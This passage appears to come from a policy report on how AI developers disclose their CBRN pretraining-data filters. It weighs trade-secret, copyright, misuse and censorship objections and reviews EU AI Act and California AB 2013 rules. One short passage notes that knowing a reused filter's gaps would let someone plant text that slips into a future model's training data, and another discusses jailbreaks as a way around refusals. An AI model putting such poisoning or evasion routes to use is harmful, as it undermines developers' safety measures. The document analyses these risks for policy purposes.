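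Whether that would work for a large model depends on how filtering scales. O'Brien wrote that EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study this but lacked the computing power, and hoped to do it in the second half of 2026. O'Brien added that if Anthropic had already done the research internally, the best outcome would be for Anthropic to write the paper.

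## Why developers withhold details and what the law asks for

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told Fortune in August 2025 that AI companies are "incredibly secretive". She said companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic reveal so little about pretraining because of competition and the risk of copyright claims. The details of a weapons filter could also help someone who is looking for hazardous text, or a government that wants to filter out political ideas. None of these reasons for withholding details applies to all nine items that a filtering study can disclose.

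### What rivals could learn

In a lawsuit against California's law on training data, the AI company xAI argued that training datasets have commercial value "precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). On appeal, it added that competitors could copy its choice of data even if xAI described only some of its sources, as Popular AI reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

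That is plausible for a list of sources, and a breakdown of removed text by source would contain one. It is much less plausible for a single overall percentage. Suppose a filter removes 1% of web pages and 20% of scientific papers, and papers make up a share w of the corpus. Then

discarded fraction = 0.01 × (1 − w) + 0.20 × w

A rival who knew both removal rates could use the discarded fraction to work out how much of the corpus is science. If that fraction is 2.9%, for example, the science share w is 10%. But the rates depend on the filter, and a real corpus mixes far more than two kinds of text, each with its own unknown share. A rival who knows only the discarded fraction therefore learns almost nothing about the mix. If the developer also released its classifier, rivals could estimate the rates by running it on similar documents, so releasing the fraction and the classifier together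 reveals more than releasing either alone.

In March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the California law while xAI's case continues. He found the trade-secret claim too general, according to PPC Land (2026). xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large or small, or that its data-cleaning methods were distinctive. The judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, so his ruling reflects the weakness of xAI's evidence so far, and other developers may have better evidence.

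### Copyright

In December 2025, a copyright lawyer for OpenAI urged California legislators not to require developers to tell copyright holders whether a training set includes their works. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025) notes that The New York Times has sued the company for infringement. A developer facing such a lawsuit has an obvious reason not to name its sources.

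A CBRN filter removes many scientific papers, and publishers own the rights to a lot of them. A list of the removed papers would show that the developer had copied them, even though the model was never trained on them. Few company lawyers would want to publish that list, even though a court might find the copying lawful. Copyright is no reason to withhold a threshold, a percentage or a test score, because these don't identify anyone's work.

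Biderman also told Fortune that she wants to keep disproving what she called a favourite story of OpenAI's, that its data is "unfathomably large" and nobody could know what is in it. Filtering makes that story harder to believe, because a filter examines every document in the corpus and can count the ones it removes.

### Filters as search tools

The removed documents are the most sensitive item, and they become more sensitive as the filter improves. The pile is richer in hazardous text than the corpus by a factor of

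enrichment = precision ÷ hazardous share of the corpus

According to the labels in O'Brien and colleagues' data, about 11% of the web pages their blocklist flagged were hazardous, compared with roughly 1% of the whole corpus. Someone reading the removed pages would therefore find hazardous ones about 12 times as often as someone reading the corpus at random. If half of the flagged pages were hazardous, they would find them about 50 times as often. EleutherAI withheld the documents it removed, even though its target was only a proxy for weapons knowledge. A developer that filters for actual weapons knowledge has a stronger reason to do the same.

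Similar worries apply to the blocklist and the classifier's weights. Anyone who has the filter can use it to find hazardous pages for purposes other than removing them, and can see which pages it misses.

The second danger is smaller than it sounds. Attackers can exploit gaps in a filter on users' requests as soon as they learn of them, but a pretraining filter runs before the model is released. Knowing its gaps is useful mainly if the developer reuses the filter, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's filters for gpt-oss, because someone could then plant text that gets past the filter and into the next model's training data.

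Publishing summary figures carries almost none of this risk. An attacker who knows that a filter's recall is 90% can infer that a tenth of the hazardous documents stayed in the training data, but not which ones.

### The censorship argument

In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue that the methods developers use to make models safe work equally well for censors. They compare pretraining filters with later training and with controls that operate while people use a model. They rate filtering as the most demanding because it requires very high computing power, a lot of expertise and access to the pretraining pipeline. It also has the deepest effect, because a model can't produce information that was absent from its pretraining unless someone supplies it later, in further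 training or in a prompt.

Filtering therefore appeals to censors for the same reason it appeals to safety researchers. Ball and Hackemann discuss the libertarian view that jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's refusals, are a kind of "freedom insurance", much as virtual private networks let people get around internet censorship. Filtering would remove that protection because jailbreaks can't extract what the model never learned.

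Citing a 2024 Financial Times article, Ball and Hackemann describe Chinese AI companies that remove "problematic" information from their data and compile lists of keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". The Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" for training. Censorship can also spread by accident. Researchers have found Western models giving censored answers in Simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the public text used to train them.

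Keeping newer filters secret would at most deny censors some refinements, because the Chinese companies were filtering by keyword before either Deep Ignorance or Anthropic's report came out. The published methods can still be used to filter other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues' method starts from a set of labelled examples and would work just as well on political essays as on virology papers, and Tice and colleagues have already used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI.

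Ball and Hackemann themselves ask developers to release their alignment policies, methods and datasets, at least to independent auditors, because outsiders otherwise can't examine what a model's makers have suppressed. More disclosure is the better conclusion to draw from their examples. If a company writes only that it filtered for "safety", readers can't tell whether it removed pathogen protocols or criticism of a government. It would help if the company published its definition of what the filter targets, especially if someone outside the company also read a sample of what was removed.

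Ball and Hackemann acknowledge that others think the danger is overstated, because a government can simply ban a model it dislikes and courts in liberal democracies protect free speech. They answer that many countries lack such protection. In the United States, the Constitution might even protect a private company that manipulates its own model.

### What developers could publish cheaply

In his comment under *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model*, Kyle O'Brien expected that a company could share far more without giving away trade secrets, and named the amount of data removed among the details that OpenAI had left out. Going through all nine items gives a mixed answer:

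| Item | Main reason to withhold it | Could a company publish it at low cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Target definition | Misuse, if very detailed | Yes, in general terms |
| Data sources | Rivals and copyright | No |
| Classifier and labels | Misuse, for the blocklist and weights | Partly: the type, size and accuracy |
| Threshold | Hardly any | Yes, though it means little without the classifier |
| Discarded fraction | Hardly any, for a single total | Yes |
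| Replacement data | Rivals and copyright | Partly: the amount and general subject |
| Model size and training tokens | Rivals | Depends on the company |
| Test results | Cost of a comparison model | Yes, if the company already has one |
| Code, data and models | All of the above | No |

The target definition is the hardest of these to judge. A rule such as "methods for making a pathogen more transmissible" reveals nothing sensitive, but one precise enough to sort borderline papers might show a reader which papers are dangerous. Only specialists can judge when a rule becomes that revealing. Perhaps for this reason, Chen and colleagues linked to an example constitution but did not print the one they used.

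A developer can report test results with little extra work only if it has already trained models with and without the filter. Anthropic had done so by 2025 with models of modest size. Training a second full-scale version of a commercial model for comparison would cost about as much as the model itself, so readers can reasonably expect results from smaller pairs at most.

The share of documents a filter discards has little commercial value, but disclosing it could embarrass the developer. Biologists may avoid a model whose developer discarded 8% of its documents, while critics may call a filter that removed 0.01% a token gesture. Publishing in detail also invites corrections. O'Brien and colleagues released enough for readers to find that they had stated the flagging rule in two ways, but readers can't check a description like "several data cleaning and filtering methods" for errors. Companies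 have understandable reasons to stay vague, but doing so for these reasons protects their reputations, not their trade secrets or the public.

### Showing the details to a few people

Developers can share details with selected people without publishing them, and some limited sharing of this kind already happens with training data. Researchers who register can get WMDP's collection of hazardous papers, which O'Brien and colleagues used to build their filter. OpenAI gave outside reviewers unpublished details of the data it used to fine-tune gpt-oss. The UK's AI Security Institute helped produce the Deep Ignorance filter, so at least one government body has the expertise to examine another developer's filter. These cases involve labelled examples, fine-tuning data and a public corpus. A commercial pretraining corpus is much larger and more valuable, and a company would guard it more closely.

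An audit by such an institute could still be fairly small. Its staff could rerun the filter on a random sample at the company's premises, where specialists could read a few hundred of the flagged documents. The institute would publish the percentage removed and the number correctly flagged, and no document would leave the building. The misuse objection is weakest here, because a government can choose people it already trusts with weapons information. The auditors would also have to inspect the training records, since the company may have run a different filter before training.

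Developers could also answer questions about single documents. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) recommends, but does not require, a version of this for copyright, in which developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from particular web domains.

A developer could do the same for its filter by letting biosecurity researchers submit documents and telling them which ones it would remove. If the researchers submitted 400 hazardous documents and the filter caught 90%, they would know its recall on documents of that kind to within about 3 percentage points. Recall is the hardest measurement to get from outside, and the developer could provide it this way without showing anyone the filter. It would need to limit the number of submissions, because someone with enough results could train a copy of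 the filter.

Publishing totals is simpler than any of this and needs no special access. Readers would have to trust the company's figures, as they already do for parameter counts and training time.

### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act has set rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The table compares the EU's documents with California's law, AB 2013.

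| Rule | Who receives the information | Does it cover CBRN filtering? |
|---|---|---|
| EU public summary of training content | The public | Only where the text is illegal |
| EU Code of Practice, transparency chapter | Regulators on request; some of it also goes to companies that build on the model | Probably, but it doesn't name CBRN |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | The AI Office; sometimes a shortened version for the public | Yes, if the developer uses the filter as a safety measure |
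| California's AB 2013 | The public | Only whether and why the developer processed its data |

None of them explicitly asks for the discarded fraction.

The public summary mostly covers sources. Developers must name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content, though smaller companies may list fewer. Developers also place the total amount of text in one of three ranges, the middle of which is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. The European Commission doesn't ask for the exact mix, and it deliberately protects "the precise manner in which providers curate the data". Developers measure the size after processing, so readers can't compare the corpus before and after filtering.

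The only part of the summary about removing harmful text covers content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. That excludes most of what a CBRN filter catches, though some weapons instructions might count as terrorist content. Developers need only describe their methods in general terms, and the template gives blacklists, keywords and classifiers as examples. This may explain why OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists types of tool that the company "may" use and gives no results.

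Open-weight models need a summary too. Developers have until August 2027 to produce one for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, which would include GPT-4o. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, too late for the extension. But even a complete summary for gpt-oss could leave out the CBRN filter that OpenAI mentioned in the model card.

Developers who break the rule can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU requires them to publish their sources, where the commercial and copyright objections are strongest, but not the share of data they discard, which would be almost no burden to disclose. The Commission wrote the template mainly to help people, above all copyright holders, exercise their legal rights. It also mentions researchers who want to evaluate the risks of training data, but the template gives them very little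 information about filters.

### What goes to the regulator

The Code of Practice calls for more detail, though mostly through private disclosure. It is voluntary, and developers may show they comply with the Act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The transparency chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) includes a form for documenting a model. In one box, the developer describes how it processed its data, including by filtering, with a suggested length of 300 words. In another, it describes its methods of detecting "unsuitable data sources". The examples given are illegal content and personal data, but the box isn't limited to them, so a description of a CBRN filter would fit there. The developer also gives the number of training tokens to two significant figures, which is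 far more exact than the ranges in the public summary.

Regulators see the form only if the AI Office asks for it, and the Office may ask only for what is strictly necessary for its work. Regulators must keep the answers confidential. Companies that build products on the model receive the box on data processing but not the one on unsuitable sources. The public has no right to either, although the Code encourages developers to consider publishing them. Ball and Hackemann write that the AI Act already makes developers disclose training methods and data to the authorities, but they don't mention that this disclosure depends largely on a regulator asking.

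The Code's safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) is the closest thing to a rule about hazardous-content filters. It applies to the most advanced models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risks. Its list of example safety measures begins with "filtering and cleaning training data", though the illustration concerns data that might teach a model bad behaviour, not weapons knowledge. A developer that signs the Code doesn't have to filter, but if it does so as a safety measure, it must describe the filtering and its limitations in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The AI Office gets this report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and can ask for a more detailed description.

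The public gets a summarised version only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Developers can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or expose sensitive commercial information, so a high-level sentence about filtering would probably be enough.

The chapter also gives independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, such as one that hasn't been trained to refuse. This access shows what most safeguards add, but not what a pretraining filter adds, because that version was trained on the same filtered data as the released one. Evaluators would need an unfiltered model for comparison, which the chapter doesn't require developers to train.

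### California's law and the case against it

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 to post a "high-level summary" of their training data on their websites (*Civil Code section 3111*). The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, the number and types of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The ninth topic is whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose.

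A developer with a CBRN filter could probably satisfy that item by writing that it processed its data for quality and safety. It would not have to disclose how the filter works, how much data it removed or whether anyone tested the result.

The first disclosures were about as general as that wording allows. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the statements from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and lacking details about particular datasets. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists kinds of sources, such as publicly available data and data from partners, for the company's systems as a whole. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects other developers to model their statements on these.

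The law sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that a legislative analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce it, and that the state's justice department has asked for money to do so.

xAI argues that the law forces it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, as well as to give up trade secrets. Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that the free-speech claim would succeed, which was not enough to suspend the law. A federal appeals court heard xAI's challenge to that decision on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, so the law remains in force. At the hearing, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends.

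In response to xAI, California has argued that the law requires only high-level descriptions. If the state wins on that argument, the summaries would stay online, but the state would have little basis for demanding a filter's test results or the fraction of data it discarded.
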